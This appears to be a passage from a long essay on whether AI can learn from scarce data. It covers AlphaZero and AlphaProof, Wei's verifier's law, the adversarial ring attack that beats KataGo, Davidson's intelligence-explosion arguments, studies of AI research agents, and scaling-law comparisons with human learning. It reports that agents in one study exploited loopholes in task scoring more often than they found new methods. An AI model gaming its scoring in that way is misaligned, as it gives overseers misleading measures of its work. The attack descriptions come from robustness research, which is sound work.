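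AlphaZero used nearly the same algorithm. According to the full results, published in *Science* in 2018, it trained for nine hours and 44 million games in chess, twelve hours and 24 million games in shogi, and thirteen days and 140 million games in Go. It then played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It won 91% of its games against the shogi champion program Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. Each training game took little computation, but DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to produce them all.

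The method is hard to use even in some games. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the level of the best human players at the video game StarCraft II, but it began by imitating hundreds of thousands of recorded human games, because random play almost never finds a sensible strategy in StarCraft II. Another successor, MuZero, learned without being given the rules, which is closer to a scientist's position. It built its own internal model of each game by playing the real game an enormous number of times, but a scientist who doesn't know how a disease works can't run millions of experiments on it to find out.

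### AlphaProof and practice for a single problem

Mathematics has no opponent to play against, so a machine needs another source of problems of the right difficulty. DeepMind's AlphaProof gets its problems from people and checks its proofs with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Thomas Hubert and colleagues described the system in full in *Nature* in 2025.

A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical English into Lean. It produced multiple versions of each, about 80 million formal statements in total. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm. If the model turns "every even number" into "every number", AlphaProof still has a definite statement that it can practise proving or disproving.

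AlphaProof then searches for proofs much as AlphaGo Zero searches for moves. Given what remains to be proved, its network suggests next steps and estimates how far the proof is from complete. Some steps split the claim into two cases, and the search must then prove both. If Lean accepts the finished proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest steps like those in it. AlphaProof can then solve problems it couldn't solve before, and the new proofs become more training data. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and went on to generate 100 million more.

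For a very hard problem, AlphaProof adds a training stage for that problem. It generates hundreds of thousands of variants of the target, such as special cases or versions with an extra assumption, and trains on them for days. If the target is a claim about all whole numbers, one variant might cover only the even ones. This partly answers Patel's arithmetic about rare successes, because a model that would solve the target once in a billion tries may solve an easier variant once in a hundred, learn from it, and progress to harder ones.

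DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students with six problems worth seven points each. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five of 609 contestants had fully solved. A second program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and the two combinatorics problems went unsolved. Together the programs scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof took two to three days for each problem it solved, while the students had nine hours for the whole contest.

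AlphaProof relied much more on people than AlphaGo Zero did. Its network trained first on existing text and code, then on a library of proofs that mathematicians had written in Lean over many years. People also wrote the million starting problems. AlphaProof then improved a great deal by training on data it generated itself, but nobody has shown that it could have started from the axioms alone, as AlphaGo Zero started from the rules of Go.

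### Mathematics in 2026

Language models have since gone further than AlphaProof, and they rely even more on human text. In 2025, DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. According to DeepMind's announcement, it worked in ordinary language from start to finish, within the contest's time limit, and human markers graded its answers. Hassabis told Manyika that the model converts each problem into a formal language and works towards a verifiably correct proof, which describes AlphaProof well but conflicts with the announcement.

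In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but two equilateral triangles with unit sides, joined along an edge, give five. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős found arrangements of large numbers of points in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found that some can, and outside mathematicians checked and confirmed the argument.

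In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that it claims also solved a Millennium Prize problem. Many came with proofs in Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians only need to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors, so people have to check those by reading them. The institute that awards the Millennium Prize waits at least two years after publication before considering a solution.

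These results are strong evidence that AI can do original work in mathematics, but weaker evidence for Silver's plan to train AI without human data. A general-purpose language model is first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including most published mathematics, and reinforcement learning then builds on that training. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the process for outsiders to tell how much each part contributed. Among the systems described here, only AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero learned without human examples. A model that starts from human text may be more useful for science, since few scientists would want an AI to rediscover known chemistry from scratch.

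Hassabis thinks that choosing the right question is the hardest part of science, and that current systems can't yet propose a conjecture as deep as the famous ones they try to solve. The proof checker Lean doesn't help with this, because it verifies only that a theorem follows from the axioms, not that it is interesting.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei tries to state in general terms where this kind of training works. He observes that some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve and half a minute to check. But some scientific claims are easy to make and slow to check. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but verifying that it is good for people would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable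 the task is. He gives five conditions for verifiability, which Go and formal proof mostly meet and a drug trial mostly doesn't.

| Wei's condition | A game of Go | A formal proof | A drug trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on what a good answer is | Yes, the rules determine the winner | Yes, once the statement is fixed | Mostly, though people weigh side effects differently |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes, once the game is over | Usually | No, often years |
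| Many answers can go through the check at once | Yes | Yes | Only with more patients and clinics |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | Yes for a whole game, less so for one move | Yes | No, chance can hide a real effect |
| Answers can be ranked by degree | Only by averaging over many games | No, a proof is valid or it isn't | Yes, in principle, by death rates for example |

Slow checking is a bigger problem than the table suggests, because running more tests at once can't make up for it. A sponsor with enough money could test a thousand drugs at once and have a thousand results after five years, but those results could only guide the next round of tests, which would take five more years. AlphaGo Zero improved because it learned from each batch of its 4.9 million games before playing the next. If it had played them all at once, it would have played every game with the random network it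 started with.

Wei's last condition is the one that drug trials meet best and proofs meet worst. A large enough trial can show that a drug that prevents a few deaths is better than one that prevents none, whereas Lean rejects a nearly correct proof just as it rejects nonsense. Partial success can therefore guide a researcher towards a better drug, while AlphaProof has to invent easier problems to get similar guidance. But the results are often too noisy to provide this guidance, even with 2,000 patients.

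Wei supports his law by noting that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of them were easy to verify. He also notes that a benchmark without a quick, reliable check would struggle to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because it means researchers have seldom measured how well AI does on tasks that are hard to check. A model might already be good at some of these tasks through skills it learned elsewhere.

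Being easy to check isn't enough to make a task learnable by trial and error. If someone multiplies two secret prime numbers to get a 600-digit number, anyone can quickly check a proposed pair of factors. But almost every guess is wrong, and a wrong guess gives no clue about where to look next, so AI can't learn from its attempts. Wei limits his law to tasks that are "possible to solve", which may exclude this case. But if we can't tell whether a task is possible until AI has solved it, we can't use the law to predict what AI will solve next.

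Wei suggests making science more verifiable by preparing the check beforehand. A mathematics problem, for example, becomes trivial to grade once someone has written the answer key. Similarly, after doctors had established that suppressing HIV in the blood keeps patients alive, researchers could judge a new drug by blood tests over some months instead of waiting for deaths. The heart drugs of the 1980s show the danger of trusting such a sign before anyone has tested it. The early trials are expensive, but they make every later drug of the same kind easier to test, and they help any AI that learns from the results.

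Machines are also suited to research that needs only a single answer. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and refines the best. One of its problems was to fit eleven hexagons of equal size into the smallest possible larger hexagon. Unlike in ordinary machine learning, it doesn't matter if the system does well only on the problem it practised on, because people wanted the answer itself. The same would be true of a cure for a disease, if a computer could score cures.

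### Blind spots in self-play

The strongest criticism of self-play comes from Go. KataGo, a program trained largely by self-play, is far stronger than any human at ordinary Go. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, and by 2023 their program was winning more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Amateurs could beat this second program, which won by exploiting one mistake in KataGo's play.

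In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a group in the shape of a ring, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. A competent human would see the danger, but KataGo's network keeps rating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. People can learn this strategy. Without a computer's help during play, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

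Self-play can leave such a gap because both sides share it. If neither copy of the program knows how to attack a ring, neither loses by misjudging one, so training doesn't correct the mistake. The program may play millions more games without reaching a position that would expose it. Its results against itself, and against people who play normally, would still look excellent.

Defenders of the method can reply that the attacker was also a machine that generated its own data. It found the flaw by playing KataGo repeatedly, and its games could be added to KataGo's training data. AlphaStar's developers used a similar approach from the start, training a league of programs, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the main ones. Defenders can argue that the flaw came from playing too narrow a range of opponents, and that more varied self-play would fix it.

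Attempts to repair this weakness have only partly worked so far. KataGo's developer added games with the ring attack to its training, and the original attackers then did much worse. Gleave and other colleagues went on to test three kinds of defense, including repeated rounds of attack and retraining and a different type of network. New attackers trained against each defended program beat all three, mostly with variations of the ring attack. The rules of Go provided a perfect simulator and a perfect verifier, and the programs could play as many games as anyone would pay for, but they still hadn't learned something human players find obvious.

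Formal proof is safer in this respect. AlphaProof's network may have blind spots too, but they can only stop it from finding a proof, because Lean rejects every invalid step. In a laboratory science, the AI at least has no opponent exploiting its weaknesses, so a model with a few odd gaps might give good advice for years.

But Reed's worry about Goodhart's law applies to an AI that designs new molecules, because its search can select molecules that score well only because its predictions are wrong. In Go, losing a game exposes the mistake within minutes, whereas a chemist has to make and test the molecule and may spend weeks on each one that fails.

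## The view that AI will invent learners that need little data

Forethought's Tom Davidson agrees that today's AI needs far too many examples. He thinks collecting enough of them for every job could take decades, but that nobody will have to. In his essay on data bottlenecks, published by Forethought on 8 September 2026, AI first becomes superhuman at AI research and uses that skill to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does. It then learns everything else from a few months of messy real-world data.

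In the first stage, which Davidson calls a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do better research, and progress accelerates even though the number of computer chips stays roughly fixed. He is writing about jobs, but the argument also applies to research on a disease with few patients. If the argument is right, the AI that later studies the disease might learn as much from 300 patients as a brilliant doctor would.

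### Networks and learning algorithms

The argument depends on the distinction between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. AlphaZero's chess network can't play Go, but the same algorithm learned both games. Engineers developed the Transformer, the network design behind language models, to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Davidson's best example is the human brain, which evolved for life on the savanna and which some people now use for string theory. A physicist can't do a doctor's job without training, but she could have learned medicine with the same brain.

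These examples show that one algorithm can learn many things, but they are weaker evidence that an algorithm that needs few examples in one field will need few in another. AlphaZero still had to play 140 million games of Go. When Google researchers first applied a Transformer to photographs in 2020, it did slightly worse than older designs after training on about 1.3 million images, and did better only after training on far more. The older designs were built to assume that a cat looks much the same wherever it is in the picture, while the Transformer had to learn this from examples.

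Assumptions like that are one of the main sources of sample efficiency, but they help only where they are true. An algorithm that learns software tasks quickly may rely on the same action always having the same result, which is often not the case in a cell culture. Davidson allows for this to some extent, since he expects good transfer only from algorithms that don't look highly specialised.

The human brain is general and needs little data, so such a learner is clearly possible. A teenager needs something like 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, according to Transformer. But people don't learn everything that fast. Nobody can learn to diagnose cancer from tables of gene activity by looking at them for 20 hours. Human efficiency may depend on assumptions that suit roads and conversations better than molecules. If so, an AI with similar assumptions would have trouble with molecules too,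 but the scientists it competed with would have just as much trouble.

### Four routes to a better learner

Davidson sees four ways to invent such learners and expects some combination of them to work. The most direct is a better algorithm for training a network from scratch. He is unsure whether this would be enough by itself, because it's unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far. He estimates that language models train on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. Forethought's earlier report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis in which the data efficiency of learning Atari games doubled every 10 to 18 months. At that rate, closing even a 100,000-fold gap would take 14 to 25 years. Davidson's view could still be right, because he expects an intelligence explosion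 to compress many years of progress into one, but it may have to compress 14 years or more.

Another route is in-context learning, which Davidson expects to improve enormously. Models now record their reasoning mostly in words. He thinks they will need to record it as strings of numbers, which researchers call neuralese, so that they can form new concepts while they work. The weights would then provide a general method of learning, and the model would store what it learned on the job in its temporary activations. He says this may require changes to model design as large as the Transformer. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI gets better at a hard task by attempting it. The results suggest that current AI struggles to learn from experience.

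Synthetic data could also help, because Davidson counts only real-world data. A model that turns one recorded case into a thousand useful practice cases has, by his count, learned from one observation. He mentions EfficientZero, which learned Atari games from about two hours of play each by practising inside its own model of the game. But it is much easier to model an Atari game from two hours of play than to model the liver from 300 patients.

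If all of this fails, automated researchers could search for a completely new approach, with thousands of copies trying different ideas at once. Davidson can't say what they would find, and the main argument for this route is that evolution produced learners that need little data.

### Judging a learner without a laboratory

Davidson answers Reed's objection that automated researchers can't judge a learning algorithm without real problems by proposing a procedure. The automated researchers would develop the algorithm on coding and mathematics, then test it on very different digital tasks, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and "byzantine government IT systems", along with a few real-world tasks. They would keep revising the algorithm until it transferred well. People can learn algebra although evolution never tested their ancestors on it, and AI companies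 can measure transfer directly and aim for it.

This seems a good answer for most office work, which already happens on computers, but less so for laboratory science. Digital tasks, like Patel's video games, tend to give quick, repeatable feedback, so success at ten of them may be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. For a test closer to laboratory science, researchers could show the algorithm the first fifty measurements from a finished chemistry project and ask it to predict the rest. That would test learning from scarce, noisy data without new experiments. But it could test how well the algorithm chooses experiments only where the original chemists had run the ones it chose. The records would also have to be unpublished, or the model might reproduce results from its training data.

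Companies own many of the unpublished records, and Davidson worries more about whether they will share them than about how long collection takes. A drug company's knowledge of its failed projects is part of its advantage over competitors. He expects AI companies to offer more than the data are worth to their owner, or to train a model that only the owner may use. In a footnote, he describes how an attempt to buy the data could fail. Three sandwich companies earn $1 a year each. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9, but if only two sold, it would earn $5, so the third could demand the $4 difference. Each company would therefore rather be the holdout. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is. In medicine, the holdout's data might be the only record of how a certain kind of drug fails.

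### The paradigm tax

In Forethought's essay, Davidson concedes two slowdowns during the explosion, one of which he calls the paradigm tax. In his account, the explosion starts when an AI company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. At that point, the AIs would be faster than people, more numerous and better read, but still worse at learning from a few examples.

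That weakness hardly matters while they work with familiar techniques. Today's models understand the Transformer well because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. Once the AIs invent a replacement, they will have no such material to learn from. Davidson compares this to general relativity, which physicists understand far better now than Einstein did in 1917. AI researchers might therefore fall behind people again when they work with techniques they invented themselves.

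The AIs could write up each invention and add the paper to the next model's training data. But a model that needs thousands of varied examples won't learn much from one paper. The AIs would have to write many papers on each new technique, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human writing. Davidson thinks they can make up for this disadvantage by using computation to generate those papers or by improving how models learn. In the long run he expects AIs to have the advantage, since thousands of copies could practise a new technique in parallel, whereas a person would need years to gain as much experience.

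A reader commenting on the essay argued that AI may need the efficient learner before the explosion can start, in which case Davidson's plan has the order backwards. Good researchers have taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and in a fast-moving field they have to keep updating it from a handful of recent results. That may take human-level sample efficiency. Davidson partly replies in his footnotes that people would at first keep doing the parts of research where data are scarce. Without those people, AI would rely on constant checking and very long deliberation, which he admits would slow research a lot. Whether that is good enough depends on how much of AI research is a matter of taste, which nobody has measured well.

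### The human-quality ceiling

The other slowdown concerns the quality of training data. Developers have improved it largely by filtering out bad text or paying experts for demonstrations, which brings the data closer to what the best people can produce. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for one such project. A system that is already better than the bankers can't improve much by copying them. Davidson calls the level of the best human work the human-quality ceiling.

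Above the ceiling, AI has to make its own examples. It can think about a problem for a week and train its successor to reach the same answer in an hour, much as AlphaZero learned from its own search. It can also set itself problems that it can't yet solve but whose answers it can check. Davidson expects this to be harder than hiring bankers but thinks it will work. He also notes that data in many areas are already near the ceiling, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the ceiling probably has little effect.

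The method needs a reliable way to tell whether the week's thinking produced a better answer. In AI research, the system can often check by running the code. A week of thinking about why a drug failed may produce an explanation that is more detailed but worse. Davidson's reasoning is therefore more convincing for the explosion than for training a superhuman biologist the same way.

### Whether progress would still accelerate

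Davidson argues that neither slowdown would stop progress from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With both slowdowns, the first step might take six months and the second six weeks. Each step would take 50% longer, but the second would still be much shorter than the first. He would be surprised if the two slowdowns together more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion.

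This reasoning assumes the handicap is about the same at each step. The table shows a made-up case in which each step would normally take half as long as the one before.

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 times at first, and 1.5 times worse at each step | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
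| 2 times at first, and twice as bad at each step | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 times at first, and three times as bad at each step | 24 | 36 | 54 | 81 |

Progress keeps accelerating as long as the handicap grows more slowly than the steps would otherwise shrink. If each step took half as long as the last, the handicap would have to double every time to cancel the acceleration, but the steps may shrink by less than that. Forecasters use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If doubling efficiency also doubles the number of automated researchers, then without the handicap each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last. For r = 3, that is 0.63, and the handicap would have to grow by almost 60% per doubling to cancel the acceleration. For r = 1.2, it is 0.89, and growth of 12% would be enough. Davidson's conclusion is therefore safe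 if progress would otherwise have accelerated sharply, but fragile if r is only a little above 1.

The handicap could plausibly grow, because each new paradigm may be further from anything people have written about, and work further above human level may be harder to check. It could also shrink, because the paradigm tax is smaller for better learners. Davidson describes the tax in two ways. In his summary, every new paradigm brings the same handicap, but in the body of the essay, the tax disappears once AI can master concepts that people never wrote about. The second version is more favorable to his conclusion, but it assumes that AI becomes a better learner.

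For sciences where data are scarce, acceleration matters less than whether anyone eventually builds a learner that needs little data. If every step took sixteen months, that learner would still arrive, but years later.

### AI research as a middling case

Data are easier to get in AI research than in drug trials, but harder to get than in Go. AI experiments run on computers, so a researcher can start one in minutes and repeat it exactly or with a single change. Davidson points out that a thousand experiments can use the same training text, whereas a thousand drug trials need a thousand groups of patients. Researchers can also often measure success quickly, for instance by testing how well a model predicts text that wasn't in its training data.

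But large experiments take a lot of computing power and time. Training a leading model takes months and a large share of a company's chips, and some ideas that help a small model don't help a big one. The 2025 report treats the fixed supply of chips and the length of training runs as the two major obstacles to an intelligence explosion. It suggests that better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs, so automated researchers could do more with the same chips. Davidson also discussed this objection in a note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He ultimately didn't find the objection convincing, though he described the note as rough.

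How much AI could speed up software progress depends on how far thinking can replace computation. Davidson guesses that AIs and people together might do ten times as much thinking as people alone. If thinking and computation matter equally, so that research output grows with the square root of each, progress would be about three times as fast. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computation a weight of about two-thirds, which would make progress only about 2.2 times as fast. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, this adjustment cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below the level at which progress would accelerate. The paper's main recommendation is to find out by experiment how far thinking can replace computation, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets.

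Davidson similarly concedes in his essay that some past advances may have worked only because developers were also training with ever more computation. If software would improve half as fast without that growth, r would halve, which he says "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". He counts this as a shortage of computation rather than data, and so outside his topic. That is fair, but either shortage would delay a biologist waiting for a better learner.

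### How well AI does AI research now

Davidson thinks that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little that demonstrates good taste. Current evidence mostly supports this view. It comes from agents, which are AI systems that work through long tasks by running code and using other tools.

AI agents are improving quickly at short, well-defined research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. OpenAI was measuring its own systems, but its researchers clearly value the agents. The median researcher said they would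 give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep them for three months.

Inventing a new kind of learner is a longer and vaguer task. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on something closer to it, and reported the results in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of credit, and six days to write their own papers. The people who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

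The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to see what went wrong. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data, which is like abandoning a promising drug after one badly run assay. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day. When their own AI reviewers criticised the work, often correctly, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the credit unspent.

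Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the result may already be out of date. But the agents' problem was that they judged their ideas badly, not that they ran out of them, as we would expect from the reader's comment about taste.

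Two larger studies in August counted how often agents come up with anything new. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) collected 252 solutions to AI research tasks, keeping the best of three attempts for each combination of model and task. A language model read the code changes and the agents' journals and sorted the solutions into eight categories. After people checked the results, only three solutions, or 1.2%, still counted as novel. Most of the others combined known techniques. When agents departed from standard methods, they were more likely to exploit a loophole in the scoring than to find a new approach that worked, which fits Reed's argument about Goodhart's law.

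*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) found that agents' solutions to machine-learning problems were more original, compared with what people had already tried, than those of medal-winning human competitors, but their originality didn't make them perform any better. This is compatible with the earlier result if agents easily produce original ideas but rarely produce ones that are also good. For automated researchers, three good ideas in 252 is a decent success rate when each test takes an hour, but a terrible one when each test is a full training run.

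### People looking for such a learner now

Human researchers are already trying to build learners that need less data. Flapping Airplanes, a company that launched in January 2026 with $180 million from Google's venture arm, Sequoia and others, wants to train large models on much less data. Sutskever's and Sutton's companies are also looking for systems that learn more like people. Investors evidently think the gap between AI and people can close, but they have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic about AI before.

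Knowing why people need so little data would help, but there is no agreed explanation. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the independent writer Gwern (2024) reviews several popular explanations and finds them all unsatisfactory. Some researchers think the brain has a better learning rule, but Gwern notes that the rules proposed for the brain perform no better than the standard method for training networks, and usually worse. Others credit children's freedom to choose what they learn about, but Gwern replies that children will watch the same video hundreds of times.

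Gwern suggests that the brain resembles an enormous network trained in an unusual way. A training setting called the learning rate controls how far each example moves the network's weights, and developers usually keep it modest. Training this way is a little like walking downhill in fog with short steps, which tend to leave you in the first hollow you reach. Gwern proposes very large steps, a huge number of weights, and a small but varied set of carefully chosen examples. The large steps would carry the network out of narrow hollows, which correspond to memorised details, and might land it in a broad valley, which corresponds to real understanding. Like people, the network would remember little of what it had read.

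Gwern rates his hypothesis "unlikely", but it could be tested by training a model with several trillion weights for relatively few steps and checking whether it handles arithmetic and deliberately misleading images better than ordinary models do. He predicts that such a network would perform poorly until near the end of training. Automated researchers would only have enough compute to test large numbers of ideas with small, short runs, and if they screened this idea that way, they would probably reject it.

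## How far machines lag behind people in learning from few examples

How much a better learner would help depends on how far today's AI lags behind people. Estimates of that lag range from a factor of a million to none, with the large estimates based on training and the small ones on in-context learning.

### A lifetime of words

In his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by age 18, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, usually a word or part of one.) Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has read 50,000 times a person's total, and one trained on 200 trillion has read a million times as much as a person.

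These figures show how much people and models read, not how much each needs to read to reach the same level. A leading model also learns things few people know, such as the tax law of many countries and most of organic chemistry. No developer seems to have measured how many tokens a model needs to reach the level of an ordinary educated adult.

One way to compare models with people is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens, roughly what a 12-year-old has heard. Their best version answered 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing would score about 25%. Most 12-year-olds would probably do better. People seem to learn much more from the same number of words, although a child has also spent those years looking at things and handling them.

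### Evolution and the senses

A common objection to Patel's comparison is that evolution had already trained the child's brain over billions of years. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to contain a trained network. It holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that each child still has to do the learning.

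This is a good reply to the idea that babies inherit something like a model's weights, but they could still inherit a few well-chosen assumptions, which take up very little space and can save a lot of data. A LessWrong essay arguing that most of the gap is an illusion describes a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, in which people played a simple video game with ladders, monsters and keys. When the researchers redrew the game so that these objects were no longer recognizable, the time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. Much of the players' apparent speed at learning therefore came from prior knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how much of that knowledge they inherited and how much they learned in childhood.

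The same essay estimates that a child's eyes have sent the brain about 300 terabytes by the age of 12, roughly 15 times the information in the text used to train a leading open model. If sensory input counts as data, the child has had more than the model. Patel answers that people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI, makes the same point about people who are both deaf and blind, and adds that leading models train on images too. So the amount of visual data can't be what makes people intelligent. But blind children still handle objects and move around, and some experience of that kind may be necessary, even if a modest amount is enough.

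Comparisons of how much data people and machines need to learn to drive also depend on what we count as the person's data. Patel says that self-driving companies have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if we count the teenager's 16 years of watching things move. Byrnes grants that counting only the 20 or so hours of practice is misleading. But he points out that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he says, companies would have used it. The essay's author guesses that there is a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is less experience than a teenager has had of the world.

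### Would a much larger model need less data?

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while Patel puts the largest models at around 5 trillion weights. Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps AI is inefficient only because it is still small. There is a formula for checking this, known as the Chinchilla law after a model that DeepMind built in 2022:

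L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find E and the constants A, B, a and b by training many models and fitting the curve.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. A compute-optimal model divides a fixed budget between size and data so that the loss is as low as possible. At that point, making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller changes nothing, because the gain and the cost cancel:

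a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term, A/N^a, is therefore b/a times as large as the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now suppose the model could have unlimited weights. The size term disappears, and the model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b, so D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With DeepMind's values of a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82 to the power 3.57, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. The result doesn't depend on the budget or the other constants, and it isn't very sensitive to the exponents (if both were 0.35, it would be 7.2). Dividing even the smaller gap of 50,000 by 8.5 leaves a gap of almost 6,000, so Patel concludes that people must be on a different curve.

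Patel's conclusion holds for compute-optimal models, but developers often depart from the optimum. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), they prefer smaller models trained on more text because these are cheaper to run. The compute-optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per weight, but some models are trained on 2,000. For the same computation, such a model is a tenth of the optimal size and is trained on ten times as much text. The size term then makes up over three-quarters of its avoidable loss, and by the same formula, unlimited weights would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 200. That is a much bigger reduction than Patel's, though still far short of a factor of 50,000. It may not apply to the very largest models, since a model with 5 trillion weights trained on 100 trillion tokens would have the optimal ratio.

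The formula also assumes that the model reads each token once, and its constants apply to only one training method, so a better method would have different ones. Nobody has tested it on anything close to an infinitely large model. The loss is an average over many kinds of text, so we can infer little from it about how many examples a model needs to learn one unfamiliar skill.

### Getting more out of the same text

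A student with only one textbook would read it several times, and language models can also reread their training text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* reports that earlier research found up to four passes over the same text to be almost as useful as fresh text. After that, the benefit shrinks quickly. With enough passes the model overfits, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

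Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, discuss a version of the Chinchilla law that includes this:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(UR)^b + P(R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes, and P and the Greek letters are further fitted constants. With a single pass, R − 1 is zero, so the last term vanishes. With more passes, the last term grows with the size of the model, so an infinitely large model would have an infinite loss. Taken literally, this law implies that making models larger is not a way to reduce the amount of data they need.

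But the penalty depends on how the models are trained. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a human lifetime. With ordinary methods, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. They then strengthened weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. With weight decay up to 30 times stronger than usual, larger models were reliably better again.

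Their other improvement was to train several models separately on the same text and average their predictions. Such a group, called an ensemble, probably helps because each model learns somewhat different patterns. Their best ensemble did as well as the ordinary method would have with 3.75 times as much data. They estimated that unlimited computation would raise this to 5.17 times.

Mandal and colleagues got further by saving many models from each training run, teaching each new one partly to imitate the one before it, and learning how much weight to give each model's predictions. After 960 passes over their 100 million tokens, they had cut the data needed by a factor of about 13. In October 2026, Baron and colleagues showed how to adjust the training settings as models grow, so that extra computation kept helping beyond the point where it had started to hurt under earlier recipes. Their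 models' perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, fell from about 28.5 to 24.5.

A 13-fold saving in data in about a year of published work is impressive, although the teams used different amounts of text and different baselines, so their results aren't exactly comparable. It would still only shrink the gap from 50,000-fold to about 4,000-fold. All these experiments were tiny by commercial standards, and Kim and colleagues tested their savings only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

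Another of their experiments may matter more for science. They took an existing language model and trained it further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on mathematics tests, slightly better than the 39.2% of one copy trained in the usual way on 73 billion. A laboratory teaching a model an obscure field would be in a similar position, because it would start with a model already trained on a lot of text. Part of the saving came from correcting the usual settings, which suggests that developers didn't try very hard to save data while text was plentiful.

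### Two hours of Atari

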